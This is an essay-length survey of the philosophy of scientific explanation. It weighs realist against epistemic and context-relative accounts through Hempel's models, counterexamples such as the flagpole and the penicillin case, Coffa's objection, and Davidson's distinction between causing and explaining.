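# Is Explanation a Fixed Relation or Relative to Context? Realist and Epistemic Accounts

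## What the dispute is about

Explanation is the relation people have in mind when they say the moon's pull explains the tides, or a blocked artery explains a death. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim opened the modern discussion in 1948. Philosophers of science have since tried to define the relation exactly, and they disagree about how much it depends on us. On a realist account, whether one fact explains another depends on the world, regardless of who asks or what anyone knows. An epistemic account defines explanation in terms of argument, belief, expectation or understanding. Many epistemic accounts, though not all, make explanation relative to context, so A can explain B in one context but not in another.

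An example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) illustrates the dispute. A physician attributes a death on the road to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brake block, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right. The dispute is over whether they have given four parts of one explanation, which would have been the same if nobody had investigated, or four explanations, each good relative to one kind of interest.

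The first reading is natural because all four items fit into a single story, in which a careless driver saw the victim too late, braked with bad brakes, and caused injuries from which the victim bled to death. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued that in a certain sense the answers still cannot be combined, because the planner and the mechanic each keep fixed what the other varies. The planner takes the car as it was, with its bad brakes, and holds that the accident need not have happened if the driver had had a clear view. The mechanic takes the turning as it was, with its shrubbery, and holds that the accident need not have happened if the brakes had been better.

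This is a weaker objection to the single story than it seems. Nobody can keep the brakes fixed and vary them within one supposition, but the two resulting conditional claims are compatible. Better brakes would have saved the victim, and so would a trimmed hedge. A full account of the accident could contain both claims, but it would not mark out either factor as *the* explanation, and here van Fraassen's argument has more force. In his example of the Irish elk, slightly greater speed, a different hoof or another food supply might have saved the species, yet biologists explain its extinction by the huge antlers that sexual selection favoured and that encumbered the males. Philosophers have proposed incompatible rules for such choices. In van Fraassen's survey, Lewis White Beck takes the cause to be the factor we control best, Ernest Nagel says that it is often one we do not control, R. B. Braithwaite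 picks the unknown factor and David Bohm the most variable one. Van Fraassen concluded that science supplies a range of objectively relevant factors and that context determines which of them are explanatory.

A realist can accept all of this as an account of what people *cite* and still deny that it applies to what explains. On this view, the whole causal history explains the death, and a speaker's interests only determine which part of it they mention. Van Fraassen replies by imagining an omniscient being that knows the whole history but has no particular interests and never prefers one description of Caesar's death (a multiple stabbing) to another (an assassination). No why-question ever arises for this being, so it has all the information but no explanation. The argument depends on the assumption that explanations exist only where there are questions for them to answer. Someone who thinks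 the brakes explained the crash before anyone wondered about it will say that the being has the complete explanation and merely has no occasion to give it.

### Two places or more

The *explanandum* is what is to be explained, and the *explanans* is what does the explaining. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), insisted that a noun is never enough to identify an explanandum. A request to explain the aurora borealis has a clear meaning only when one can restate it as a question of the form "why is it the case that p?", such as why the lights normally appear only at high northern latitudes, or why they come and go. The same holds for single events. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 has endless aspects, including the fact that a museum in Naples now displays the remains of certain victims, and Hempel thought it pointless to ask for a complete explanation of all of them. Which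 aspects an inquirer means depends on the context of the inquiry.

That accounts for some of the variety in Hanson's case. As van Fraassen himself remarks, the physician explains the fatality as the death of a human organism, and the mechanic explains it as a car-crash fatality. If these are two explananda, we should expect two explanantia, and the difference does not show that explanation is relative. But this does not account for all of the variety, because the mechanic and the planner may both be explaining why the car struck the victim and still give different answers.

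"Explains" is *factive* if A explains B only when A and B are both true. For example, a defect in the brakes explains nothing if the brakes were sound. Van Fraassen observes, however, that people still say Newton's theory explains the tides although they know the theory is incorrect. He also notes that Darwin plainly allowed that a false theory *could* explain, since he argued only that a false one would hardly explain so much so well. Hempel accommodated such talk by distinguishing true explanations, whose explanans is true, from *potential* explanations, whose explanans has the right form but may be false. The phlogiston theory of combustion, now discarded, explained some things about burning in this weaker sense. The usage van Fraassen collects therefore does not refute the view that "explains" is factive, but anyone who holds that view must account for sentences in which people credit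 false theories with explaining.

Now take the bare form "A explains B". It has two places, and once something fills each of them there is nowhere to put a date, a person or a purpose. Those who think that explanation is relative to something use longer forms:

- A explains B *to person P*. Hempel recognised this everyday sense and set it aside.
- A explains B *relative to theory T*. Van Fraassen uses this form to regiment talk of theories that explain.
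- A explains B *in contrast to the alternatives X, under relevance relation R*. The alternatives make up the *contrast class*, for example that the car stopped in time or swerved into the hedge. The *relevance relation* is the kind of connection that an answer must bear to the explanandum in order to explain it, such as being a cause of it.
- A explains B *relative to epistemic state K*, where K is what some person believes and how strongly, usually modelled by probabilities.
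- A explains B *by the standards of community C*, for instance a scientific discipline.

How many things explanation relates does not settle the dispute. "Lies between" relates three things, and it is as much a matter of fact as "lies north of", which relates two. A realist could therefore add a contrast class as a third term and maintain that the world settles whether the relation holds. An epistemic state is harder for a realist to accommodate as the third term, because A may then explain B relative to one person's beliefs and not relative to another's, even though the brakes, the hedge and the road are the same for both.

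In the two-place form, explanation can be said to *hold eternally*. This means that if the brake failure explains the death, it does so at every time and for everyone, including those who never hear of it. It does not imply that the explanans lasts for ever, since the brakes failed on one particular afternoon, or that things could not have gone otherwise. The model is what the logician W. V. Quine called an eternal sentence, one whose truth does not change with the occasion of utterance. "I am happy now" is not eternal, because its truth depends on who says it and when. Van Fraassen grants that scientists can state their theories in eternal sentences, but he denies that this carries over to the word "explains", which he calls "radically context-dependent".

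In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, reprinted from the same book, van Fraassen shows that a context-dependent sentence can generally be replaced by one that does not depend on context. For example, if someone said in 1978 that twenty years earlier it was still possible to prevent the population explosion "in that country", we can express the same claim by naming the year 1958 and India. One could treat "explains" in the same way by writing the contrast class and the relevance relation into the sentence. The truth of the longer sentence would then not depend on context, as realists want. The dispute is about the short sentence. The plainest realists hold that "A explains B" is complete as it stands, while van Fraassen holds that it leaves something out, just as "Anna is a neighbour" leaves out whose neighbour she is.

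### Three questions under one pair of labels

Writers use "realist" and "epistemic" in different senses, which causes some of the disputes over explanation. They apply the terms to at least three distinct questions.

One question is what kind of thing an explanation is. In *The Meta-Explanatory Question*, Franklin-Hall distinguishes philosophers who analyse acts of communication, those who take explanations to be representations or texts, and those who take them to be facts. In Hanson's case, the candidates would be the barrister's speech to the court, the written argument behind it, and the negligence itself. The third view is the *ontic conception*, on which explanations are, or consist in, things in the world such as causes and mechanisms. Franklin-Hall calls the view that explanations are texts "epistemic", a narrower use of the word than the one explained above. Everyday speech does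 not settle the question because, as van Fraassen notes, someone who exclaims "There is the explanation!" may be pointing to a fact, a theory or a thing.

Another question is whether the correctness of an explanation varies with context. Franklin-Hall calls those who say it does "relativists" and distinguishes two sorts. Some, such as van Fraassen, tie correctness to a particular conversation. Others tie it to a discipline, such as Peter Godfrey-Smith, who writes that what scientists seek under the name of explanation varies across science. Both sorts reject the timeless constraints on explanation that Hempel and most of his successors tried to formulate.

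The dispute is also separate from the question of whether atoms, fields and the other unobservable entities of science exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* uses that question to define realist and epistemic interpretations. On a realist interpretation, the entities that an explanation posits actually exist, and on an epistemic interpretation they may be only useful devices for organising experience. There is a historical reason for linking the two issues. One argument for scientific realism is that science aims at explanations and only what is true can explain, so science aims at true theories, including true theories of what nobody can observe. Van Fraassen, who thought that accepting a theory requires only the belief that it fits the observable phenomena, developed his account of explanation partly to block that argument. But a view about explanation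 does not require a particular view about unobservable entities. Hanson's puzzle arises even though the blood, brakes, driver and hedge are all observable. Whether or not people believe in electrons, they can hold either that what explains what varies with the question or that the hedge explains the crash whoever is asking.

Because the questions are separate, an account can be epistemic and yet timeless, though the labels hide this. Hempel's is the clearest case. He took an explanation to be an argument showing that the explanandum was to be expected, and he compared it with a mathematical proof. A beginner and a mathematician may differ over which proofs they find satisfying or intelligible, but mathematics needs, and has, a notion of proof that does not depend on either of them. Hempel wanted a notion of explanation that was independent of its audience in the same way. He tells of a man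 whose house turned cold whenever he watched television in winter, because the set stood directly under the thermostat, warmed it and so shut off the heating. How much the man had to be told depended on what he already knew, but whether these facts, together with the relevant laws, imply that the heating would go off does not depend on him. Hempel's account therefore defines explanation in epistemic terms, but at least where the argument is deductive, what counts as an explanation is fixed, as realists require.

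The opposite combination is also possible. Wesley Salmon, a leading defender of the ontic conception, located explanation in the causal processes that lead up to an event. On van Fraassen's description of this theory, everyday explanations point to processes whose full description would give the whole explanation. In the case of the road death, the doctor and the planner can point to different parts of the same causal network. Context influences which part each of them cites, but it never makes anything explanatory. Franklin-Hall reports that defenders of the traditional project similarly attribute much of the variety in scientists' explanations to conversation rather than to the norms of explanation.

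The word "pragmatic" has caused similar trouble. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein, himself a critic of the standard models, warned that some critics and some champions may not mean the same thing by it. Hempel and van Fraassen mean nearly the same thing, that a notion is pragmatic if it involves the people who use the language. They disagree about whether a concept of explanation remains when those people are left out. Hempel thought it does, just as one can study what the name "Cicero" refers to without asking who is speaking. Van Fraassen's contrasting example is the word "I", whose reference can't be studied without considering the speaker. Much of the dispute is about whether "explains" is more like "Cicero" or more like "I".

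### Two tests

One way to judge the rival accounts is by how well they fit ordinary talk, including scientists' talk. Between 65 and 50 million years ago, India moved towards Eurasia at 14 centimetres a year, twice as fast as continents approach each other today. Franklin-Hall describes how some geologists explain this by the push of a rising column of lava and others by two subduction zones between the continents. Both groups argue as if one answer could simply be correct, without naming an audience for whom it would be correct. That favours the two-place form, though only mildly, because people who share a context seldom need to mention it. Speakers also say that one theory explains more or better than another, which treats *explanatory power* as a matter of degree. A relation that either holds or doesn't hold does not by itself account for such comparisons.

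Hempel was impatient with people who ignored the limits of this test. People also speak of explaining the rules of a contest or how to bake a Sacher torte, but he saw no reason for a theory of scientific explanation to cover these uses. He compared this to expecting a theory of mathematical proof to cover the word "proof" in "86 proof Scotch". A misfit counts against an account only when it concerns answers to why something is the case.

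The other test is whether an account distinguishes explanations from reasons and from causes. Hempel distinguished them from reasons for belief. If someone says "He must have died of a heart attack" and another person asks why, the question calls for evidence. The answer might cite what the man's widow told the doctor, which is a reason to believe he had a heart attack but doesn't explain it. Hempel held that every adequate explanation also supplies potential grounds for believing that its explanandum is true. The converse is plainly false, and anyone who bases an account of explanation on argument or expectation has to say why some grounds for belief don't explain.

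Realist accounts run the corresponding risk of treating explanation as merely citing a cause, which makes it hard to say why the Irish elk's hooves do not explain its extinction as well as its antlers do. Hanson came close to merging the two notions when he wrote that "there are as many causes of x as there are explanations of x", and he describes his four professionals as setting out the *cause* of death. Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Cause and Context* that context helps to fix the meaning of causal claims. If that is right, the four answers may differ because the meaning of "the cause" shifts from speaker to speaker, and the example does not show whether the meaning of "explains" shifts too.

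## Hempel's logical account and its relativity to knowledge, 1948 to 1974

Hempel's comparison of explanation with proof rests on a model that he worked out in detail with Paul Oppenheim. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, considered a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises swiftly. Written out, their explanation is a deduction:

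- Laws: Glass and mercury expand as they get hotter, and mercury expands considerably more than glass. Heat reaches the contents of a glass tube by passing through the glass.
- Particular facts: The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. Someone has just put it into hot water.
- Conclusion: The column drops while only the tube has expanded, and rises once the heat reaches the mercury.

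Hempel came to call this the *deductive-nomological* model, from the Greek *nomos*, law. He and Oppenheim set four conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws, and the deduction must fail without them. The explanans must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could test it. It must also be true. They noted that the demand for empirical content is strictly redundant, because anything that entails a description of an observable event has a testable consequence.

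The demand for laws excludes trivial deductions. "The soap bubbles first expanded and then receded" entails that they first expanded, but does not explain it. The demand also excludes accidental generalisations. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, this does not explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald, or give any reason to think that another man would be bald if he joined. By contrast, we can use a law about gases to infer how an unheated gas would have behaved if someone had heated it. Hempel admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of a law. He could not define laws as the generalisations that explain, because he was using laws to define explanation.

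Hempel and Oppenheim also considered requiring that the explanans be strongly supported by the evidence rather than true. They rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation at one time and stop being one later, when new evidence told against it. They argued that people would say instead that the account had never been correct. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel doubted this argument because "correct" can mean either true or well supported. He therefore kept both notions. An explanation is *true* if its explanans is true, regardless of the date or whether anyone knows it. Whether it is *well confirmed* depends on the evidence available at the time.

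The model is epistemic because the deduction is meant to show that the explanandum was to be expected. In 1965 Hempel made this a condition for explanations of every kind. Otherwise, he argued, nobody would have adequate reason to say "That explains it". It follows that any explanation could have served as a prediction if somebody had known the explanans early enough. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that sometimes nobody could have known it. In his example, a man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy, and the killing is the only evidence that his jealousy was strong enough to make him kill.

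Hempel accepted such explanations and called them *self-evidencing*. Astronomers can likewise explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the hydrogen or calcium in its atmosphere, even if the lines are their only evidence of those elements. This isn't circular, because the explanation isn't meant to prove that the lines exist. Hempel's condition concerns what someone who had the premises would have reason to expect. This is a matter of logic even if nobody ever had them, so an account based on expectation can still be timeless.

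### Flagpoles, barometers and pills

People often have excellent grounds for expecting something that those grounds do not explain, and critics used such cases as counterexamples. Salmon describes the standard ones in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. The best known comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Suppose a 12-metre flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 20.8 metres. This deduction explains the shadow's length. But someone who starts with the shadow's length can multiply it by the same tangent to deduce the pole's height. The second deduction also meets all four conditions, yet hardly anyone would say the shadow explains the height.

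Hempel discussed a case of the same form. The period T of a simple pendulum depends on its length l and the acceleration of free fall g, according to the law T = 2π√(l/g). From a length of 100 centimetres one can deduce a period of about two seconds, and from the period one can deduce the length. Hempel granted that people are much more willing to say that the length explains the period than the reverse. He suggested that they may be thinking that we can change the length at will and so control the period, but not the reverse. He called this "questionable", because we can also change the period at will by changing the length. While the pendulum stays in one place, neither can change without the other. He concluded that common sense offers no clear grounds for deciding which deductions explain.

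This reply concedes the point at issue. If we can change the period only by changing the length, but can shorten the string without first changing the period, the relation between the two quantities is asymmetric. The asymmetry is clearer with the flagpole, because its shadow shortens towards noon while its height stays the same.

In effect, Hempel treated the preference for one direction as merely pragmatic, a fact about which deductions people find natural. He did not use the word "pragmatic" here, though he and Oppenheim had used it for the difference between explaining an event that has happened and predicting one that has not. He was even willing to accept explanations that cite later events. A beam of light going from A to B takes the quickest path, so one can deduce that it passed through some point C on the way from the fact that it later reached B. Hempel recognised that people may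 be uneasy about this because later events do not bring about earlier ones. But he could find no precise meaning for "bringing about", so he saw no reason to deny that the deduction explains.

In another standard case, a barometer falls sharply and a storm follows. If there is a law that storms always follow such falls, the law and the reading together entail the storm. Yet the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Hempel responded to a similar case by questioning the law. Doctors can predict the later symptoms of measles from small white spots that appear early in the mouth, but we would not say that the spots explain those symptoms. Hempel suggested that we hesitate because we doubt that the symptoms *always* follow. Perhaps a small local injection of the virus would produce the spots without the full disease. The same answer works for the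 barometer, since anyone can make one fall without a storm by pumping the air out of a chamber that contains it. It does not work for the flagpole, because the geometry holds without exception in both directions.

Neither answer helps with John Jones, who has regularly taken his wife's birth-control pills and has not become pregnant. No man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, and no man would if he started taking them tomorrow. The generalisation therefore passes the test that the school-board generalisation failed, and the deduction is valid, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. Henry Kyburg made the same point with table salt that dissolves in water after someone casts a "dissolving spell" on it. Salmon notes that technical devices can exclude such cases from the deductive model. One could, for example, forbid any condition that a true law makes superfluous.

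These cases are evidence against defining explanation through expectation, but not evidence that explanation varies with the audience. The shadow gives a surveyor and a passer-by equally good grounds for a belief about the pole's height, and on the usual judgement it explains the height to neither. Van Fraassen later challenged that judgement with a story in which a tower's shadow does explain the tower's height.

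### Explaining something to someone

Hempel set aside the *pragmatic* sense of "explain", in which an account explains something to one person and not to another. He did so because he thought scientists mean their explanations to be objective in the same way as the laws they base them on, which have the same implications and evidential support no matter who tests or applies them.

Hempel contrasted this with the view of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that to explain a situation is to reduce it to elements so familiar that our curiosity rests. Hempel replied that scientists often explain the familiar by the unfamiliar. Everyone knows the night sky is dark, but in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers showed that this is puzzling, because in a static universe with evenly distributed stars the whole sky should be bright. The theory of an expanding universe explains the darkness, and it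 is far stranger than what it explains. Familiarity is not sufficient for explanation either. Some people explained telepathy by a "common subconscious" that joins separate minds as the sea floor joins islands. The image may satisfy a questioner, but it provides no testable hypothesis. Hempel's examples refute Bridgman's version of a pragmatic account, but they leave open whether an explanation depends on its audience in some other way, for instance through the question the audience is asking.

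Scriven attacked the model on different grounds, arguing that people can explain events without laws. In his most famous example, someone's knee knocks a table, an ink bottle tips over and the ink ruins the carpet. That person can explain the stain with complete confidence without knowing any law from which it follows. As Salmon describes Scriven's view, a law may help to justify such an explanation if somebody doubts it, but the explanation was complete without the law.

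Hempel defended his account by separating what a causal statement claims from the evidence for it. We may be quite certain that the knock caused the stain, but in saying so we still commit ourselves to the claim that, under certain conditions, such a knock is always followed by such a stain. He compared a causal statement that leaves those conditions unspecified to a note saying that there is treasure hidden somewhere. This defence protects the claim that explanations depend on laws, but it weakens the link between explanation and expectation. The person who knocked the table is committed only to the existence of an argument showing that the stain was to be expected. They don't have that argument, yet they seem to understand perfectly well why the carpet is ruined. A realist can still welcome the example, because it doesn't make explanation relative: the knock ruined the carpet whoever asks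 about it.

Bromberger started from the state of the person who asks. In a 1962 paper, which Salmon recounts, he contrasted two things he did not know. He did not know the height of Kilimanjaro, but he could think of thousands of answers that nothing he knew ruled out, namely any whole number of feet between 100 and 30,000. He also did not know why kettles hum just before the water boils, and here he could rule out every answer he could think of. Bromberger called this second situation a *p-predicament*. A person is in one if they believe that a question has a right answer but see decisive objections to every answer they can think of. In a *b-predicament*, the right answer is not among those the person can think of. Roughly, to explain something to someone is to know the right answer and to supply the facts and instruction they need to escape such a predicament. A guide who tells a tourist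 the height of Kilimanjaro has therefore not explained anything.

Explaining in this sense is relative to a person, because one person may be in a predicament when another is not. But Bromberger's definition assumes that the question has a right answer and that the explainer knows it. Salmon points out that Hempel and Oppenheim were trying to say what makes an answer right, and Bromberger acknowledged that his analysis did not do so. A realist can therefore accept Bromberger's whole analysis as an account of teaching.

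Bromberger tried to fill the gap in 1966. He proposed that we ask why when something departs from a general rule, and that a correct answer cites what makes that thing an exception. For example, the rule "No pendulum has a period of two seconds" is false, but near the earth's surface it becomes true if we add "unless it is 100 centimetres long". The length therefore explains the period. The reverse fails, because "No pendulum is 100 centimetres long unless it has a period of two seconds" is false of a pendulum that hangs at rest. The proposal appears to solve the flagpole problem without appealing to anyone's interests, though the result seems to depend on how we describe the class. If the rule is about *swinging* pendulums, the reversed sentence is also true. Salmon reports that Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the proposal fails even for the deductive explanations Bromberger meant it to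 cover.

### Statistical explanation and its ambiguity

Many scientific explanations cite probabilities instead of exceptionless laws, and Hempel thought it wrong to dismiss them as failed deductions. In an *inductive-statistical* explanation of a particular event, the explanans combines a statistical law (things of kind F are G with probability r) with the fact that some individual is F. These premises give us reason to expect, with probability r, that the individual is G, but they do not entail it. Hempel required r to be close to 1, though he thought any exact minimum would be arbitrary.

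The demand for high probability follows from the idea that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. Scriven had already produced a case against this demand. Paresis, a disease of the nervous system, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but only about a quarter of them get it. We explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis, although we would have predicted that the patient would not develop it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition is not enough to explain an event. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why someone won. He suggested that when we cite syphilis, we tacitly assume that the patient had some special susceptibility, which would have made the disease predictable had we known of it. That may be true, but it is a guess about medicine. If there is no such susceptibility, Hempel has to say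 that nothing explains why this patient developed paresis and others with untreated syphilis did not.

Salmon argued that high probability is not sufficient either. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't. He held that the explanans must change the probability of the explanandum.

Hempel himself discovered a deeper problem. John Jones has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Suppose that 95 per cent of infections treated in this way clear up, but that only 5 per cent do so if the strain is resistant to penicillin, and that Jones's strain is resistant. We can then construct two arguments:

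| | Argument for recovery | Argument against recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical law | Infections treated with penicillin clear up with probability 0.95 | Treated infections with a resistant strain clear up with probability 0.05 |
| Particular facts | Jones has the infection and takes penicillin | Jones has the infection, takes penicillin and has a resistant strain |
| Conclusion | Jones recovers, with probability 0.95 | Jones does not recover, with probability 0.95 |

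All the premises can be true together. If 4 per cent of treated infections are resistant and 98.75 per cent of the others clear up, the overall rate is 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.9875 = 0.95. Yet the arguments support opposite conclusions equally strongly, a problem Hempel called the *ambiguity* of statistical explanation. Deductive explanations cannot be ambiguous in this way. If *all* treated infections cleared up, those with a resistant strain would too, and no further truth about Jones could undermine the deduction.

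We cannot require an explanation to take account of everything we know, because we usually know that an event has happened before we explain it. If our evidence includes Jones's recovery, the probability of his recovery on that evidence is 1, and the statistical law adds nothing. Hempel therefore proposed a weaker rule, the *requirement of maximal specificity*. Let K be the set of all statements that science accepts at a given time, and suppose that we want to explain why b is G by citing the probability r of G among Fs. The explanation is acceptable only if, for every narrower class within F to which K and the premises assign b, K and the premises also imply that the probability of G in that class is r. Hempel made an exception for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone. Without it, the class of treated patients who recovered, among whom the probability of recovery is trivially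 1, would disqualify every statistical explanation of a recovery.

The argument from penicillin can meet this requirement while nobody knows that Jones's strain is resistant, but not once the laboratory reports it. Hempel gave a similar example from physics. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so a sample of 10 milligrams will almost certainly shrink to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams in 7.64 days. If it does, the half-life explains why. Temperature and pressure don't matter, because the theory implies that they leave the probability unchanged. But suppose that somebody measured the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams. Only a very improbable spurt of decay could then have brought it below 2.6 milligrams in time, and the half-life would no longer provide an acceptable explanation. If the sample had contained the same amount but nobody had measured it, the explanation would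 have stood.

Hempel himself concluded that statistical explanation of particular events is "essentially relative to a given knowledge situation". He stressed that this means more than that scientists may be wrong about their laws. If the premises of a deductive explanation are true, the explanation is true at any time, whatever anyone believes. But true premises are not enough for a statistical explanation, and there is no such explanation until we specify a knowledge situation K. Hempel's account therefore makes statistical explanations relative to context, but not deductive ones.

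### Coffa's objection

The philosopher Alberto Coffa thought that this second half was not a theory of explanation. In *Hempel's Ambiguity*, Coffa (1974) gave the example of a well-confirmed chair, a notion that makes sense because we know what a chair is and can have evidence that something is one. A well-confirmed deductive explanation makes sense for the same reason, as an argument that we have grounds to consider a true explanation. But Hempel held that there are no true statistical explanations. So if a statistical argument is acceptable relative to K, that can't mean that people who know K have reason to consider it a true explanation, and Coffa could not see what else would make it explanatory.

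Coffa also asked what makes deductive explanations explain, and answered that they identify features of the world that are responsible, by law, for the event. If a feature could be responsible for an event without determining it, then a description of that feature would be a true statistical explanation. By denying that there are true statistical explanations, Hempel implied that no such features exist. Coffa called Hempel's relative notion of statistical explanation a "placebo". It also has the odd consequence that we can lose an explanation by learning more. The more we learn about Jones, the more narrow classes we can place him in, and the likelier it becomes that recovery has a different probability in one of them. Coffa remarked that an omniscient God might find no statistical explanations, because "He knows too much".

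Whether an argument satisfies maximal specificity relative to K is a question of logic, and a doctor who has overlooked a laboratory report can be wrong about it. So it is not quite fair to object that Hempel leaves us only with explanations that *seem* adequate to someone. Being acceptable relative to K resembles being probable on the evidence, which is different from striking someone as probable. But Coffa's question remains, because an argument can stand in an objective relation to what scientists know without identifying anything that was responsible for the recovery.

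Coffa imagined Hempel replying that the question is confused, because an explanation is just whatever the scientific community counts as one. He answered with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who asked how many legs a dog has if you call its tail a leg. The answer is four, because calling a tail a leg does not make it one. Coffa argued that we learn a word like "knowledge" partly from examples and partly from conditions that override the examples, so we withdraw a claim to knowledge when the statement turns out to be false. He thought "explanation" works the same way. The streptococcus case supports him, because when the laboratory report arrives, the natural comment is "We thought the penicillin explained his recovery, but it didn't", not "It explained his recovery until this morning". In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim had said the same about explanations that new evidence refutes.

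Coffa also doubted that Hempel's argument forced him to make statistical explanation relative to knowledge. Hempel had offered a proof that maximal specificity removes ambiguity for any knowledge set K, and the proof used no feature of K that the set of all truths lacks. If it had worked, it would also have removed the ambiguity when K contains all true statements, as it would for an omniscient being. Hempel would then have had a notion of true statistical explanation, and the relativity would have been unnecessary. But Richard Grandy refuted the 1965 proof, and Coffa found an unjustified assumption in the replacement that Hempel published in 1968. Without a successful proof, Hempel had not shown that making explanation relative to knowledge removed the ambiguity.

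If K contained every truth, it is unclear whether any explanation would pass the test. For example, Jones may have been born at the moment a Chinese mandarin sneezed, and recovery may happen to be rarer among people born at such moments. Coffa proposed counting only those narrower classes that a law of nature connects with the outcome, so that the resistant strain matters but the sneeze does not. On this view, the argument from penicillin is a true explanation only if no further lawful factor, known or unknown, altered Jones's chances. If such factors determine whether each patient recovers, there are no true statistical explanations of recoveries, only deductive ones that nobody can yet give. But if some laws are irreducibly statistical, there can be true statistical explanations that do not depend on what anyone knows. Hempel accepted that quantum theory has such laws. He also took a probability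 to be a disposition of things, such as the tendency of a four-sided die to land on a given face about once in four throws. He therefore already accepted much of what a timeless notion of statistical explanation requires.

The remedy is unfinished, and Coffa offered it only as a speculation. The amounts of radon left an hour before the end and one second before the end are both lawfully connected with the final amount. Unless some rule limits the times from which such facts may come, the half-life and the original 10 milligrams will never be enough. The only limit in Coffa's definition is the phrase "during the appropriate time interval".

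A lawful connection between two events also seems too weak to show that one explains the other. In a case Coffa took from Scriven, an atom bomb falls on a bridge, but a tonne of dynamite destroys the bridge a fraction of a second before the bomb explodes. Coffa held that the dynamite explains the collapse because it was the "nomically operant" feature of the situation. Yet a law connects atom bombs with ruined bridges just as firmly as one connects dynamite with them. The difference is that the dynamite brought the bridge down, and Hempel could find no precise meaning for "bringing about".

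## How explanations differ from causes and from reasons, 1963 to 2016

There is good evidence that explanations differ from reports of causes. Much of it is in two papers, from 1963 and 1967, that Davidson (2001) collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*. If Hempel had found a precise meaning for "bringing about", he could have said that to explain an event is to say what brought it about. That definition would have handled the dynamite, flagpole and barometer cases, but it would also have made an explanation nothing more than a report of causes.

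### Describing the same event differently

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) describes a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It follows that the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. This sounds odd but is true, because the new phrases pick out the same two events, and whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them. Yet "because of the event reported on page 5" hardly explains the catastrophe.

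Davidson argued in 1967 that "caused" stands for a relation between two events, so a true causal claim stays true when we replace its description of either event with another true description of the same event. "Explains" does not allow this substitution, because "explanations typically relate statements, not events". So if the substitution can make a true claim false, the claim is explanatory and not purely causal. In an extreme case, if a short circuit caused a fire, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because "the cause of the fire" describes the short circuit, but the sentence explains nothing.

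Davidson also used the distinction to argue, against a common view, that our description of a cause can be partial when the cause itself is not. John Stuart Mill held that when a man slips on a ladder and dies, the slip is only part of the cause, because other factors, such as his weight, also mattered. Davidson replied that if the man weighed twelve stone, his fall was the fall of a twelve-stone man whether or not anyone mentions his weight. A fuller description may improve the explanation without adding anything to the cause.

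Ordinary speakers do not observe the distinction between causing and causally explaining. They may say that a collapse was caused not by the fact that a bolt gave way but by the fact that it gave way so suddenly. If the bolt gave way only once, its giving way and its sudden giving way are the same event, and that event cannot both cause the collapse and fail to cause it. Davidson therefore read "caused" in such sentences as "causally explains".

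Strawson (1992) drew a similar distinction in *Analysis and Metaphysics*, in an essay first published in 1985. He described causality as a natural relation, which holds between things that have a place and a date, and explaining as an "intellectual or rational" relation, which holds between facts or truths. For example, a statesman's death occurs on a certain day, but the fact that he died just when he did does not occur on any day. That fact may explain why negotiations broke down. Strawson thought it confused to say that one event causes or explains another "under a description". In his view, an event causes its effects however we describe it, but to explain something we must select the right facts about the event.

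### The slingshot

Davidson had an argument against treating causes as facts too, as one might do to bring causes and explanations back together. Philosophers call it the *slingshot* because it is so short. It concerns sentences such as "The fact that a short circuit occurred caused it to be true that there was a fire", and it relies on two rules that seem safe. The *equivalence rule* lets us replace a sentence with a logically equivalent one, and the *reference rule* lets us replace a term with another that refers to the same thing. By the reference rule, if the short circuit caused it to be true that there was a fire in Jones's house, and Jones's house is the oldest building on Elm Street, then the short circuit caused it to be true that there was a fire in the oldest building on Elm Street.

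Let V be the class of all things x such that x = x, which is the class of everything. Let F be the class of all things x such that x = x *and there was a fire*. If there was a fire, F contains everything, and if there was not, it contains nothing. "There was a fire" is therefore equivalent to "F = V". Let N be the class of all things x such that x = x *and Nero fiddled*, and suppose that Nero did fiddle. The argument then runs as follows:

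1. The fact that a short circuit occurred caused it to be true that there was a fire.
2. The fact that a short circuit occurred caused it to be true that F = V (by the equivalence rule).
3. The fact that a short circuit occurred caused it to be true that N = V (by the reference rule, because F and N both contain everything and so are the same class).
4. The fact that a short circuit occurred caused it to be true that Nero fiddled (by the equivalence rule).

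Any other true statement could replace the statement that Nero fiddled, and the same steps work on the first half of the sentence. Every fact would then cause every other fact. Davidson concluded that causation relates events and that sentences do not express causes.

The argument also applies to explanation if explanation relates facts and obeys both rules. The short circuit would then explain why Nero fiddled. Davidson avoided this by grouping "explains" with verbs such as "forgot", for which neither rule can be relied on. Someone can forget that there was a fire in Jones's house without forgetting that there was one in the oldest building on Elm Street. This fits an epistemic account, because what people remember, expect or understand depends on how they think of things. It is harder to reconcile with realism, because a realist has to say why an explanation should depend on our choice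 of words if it is part of the world.

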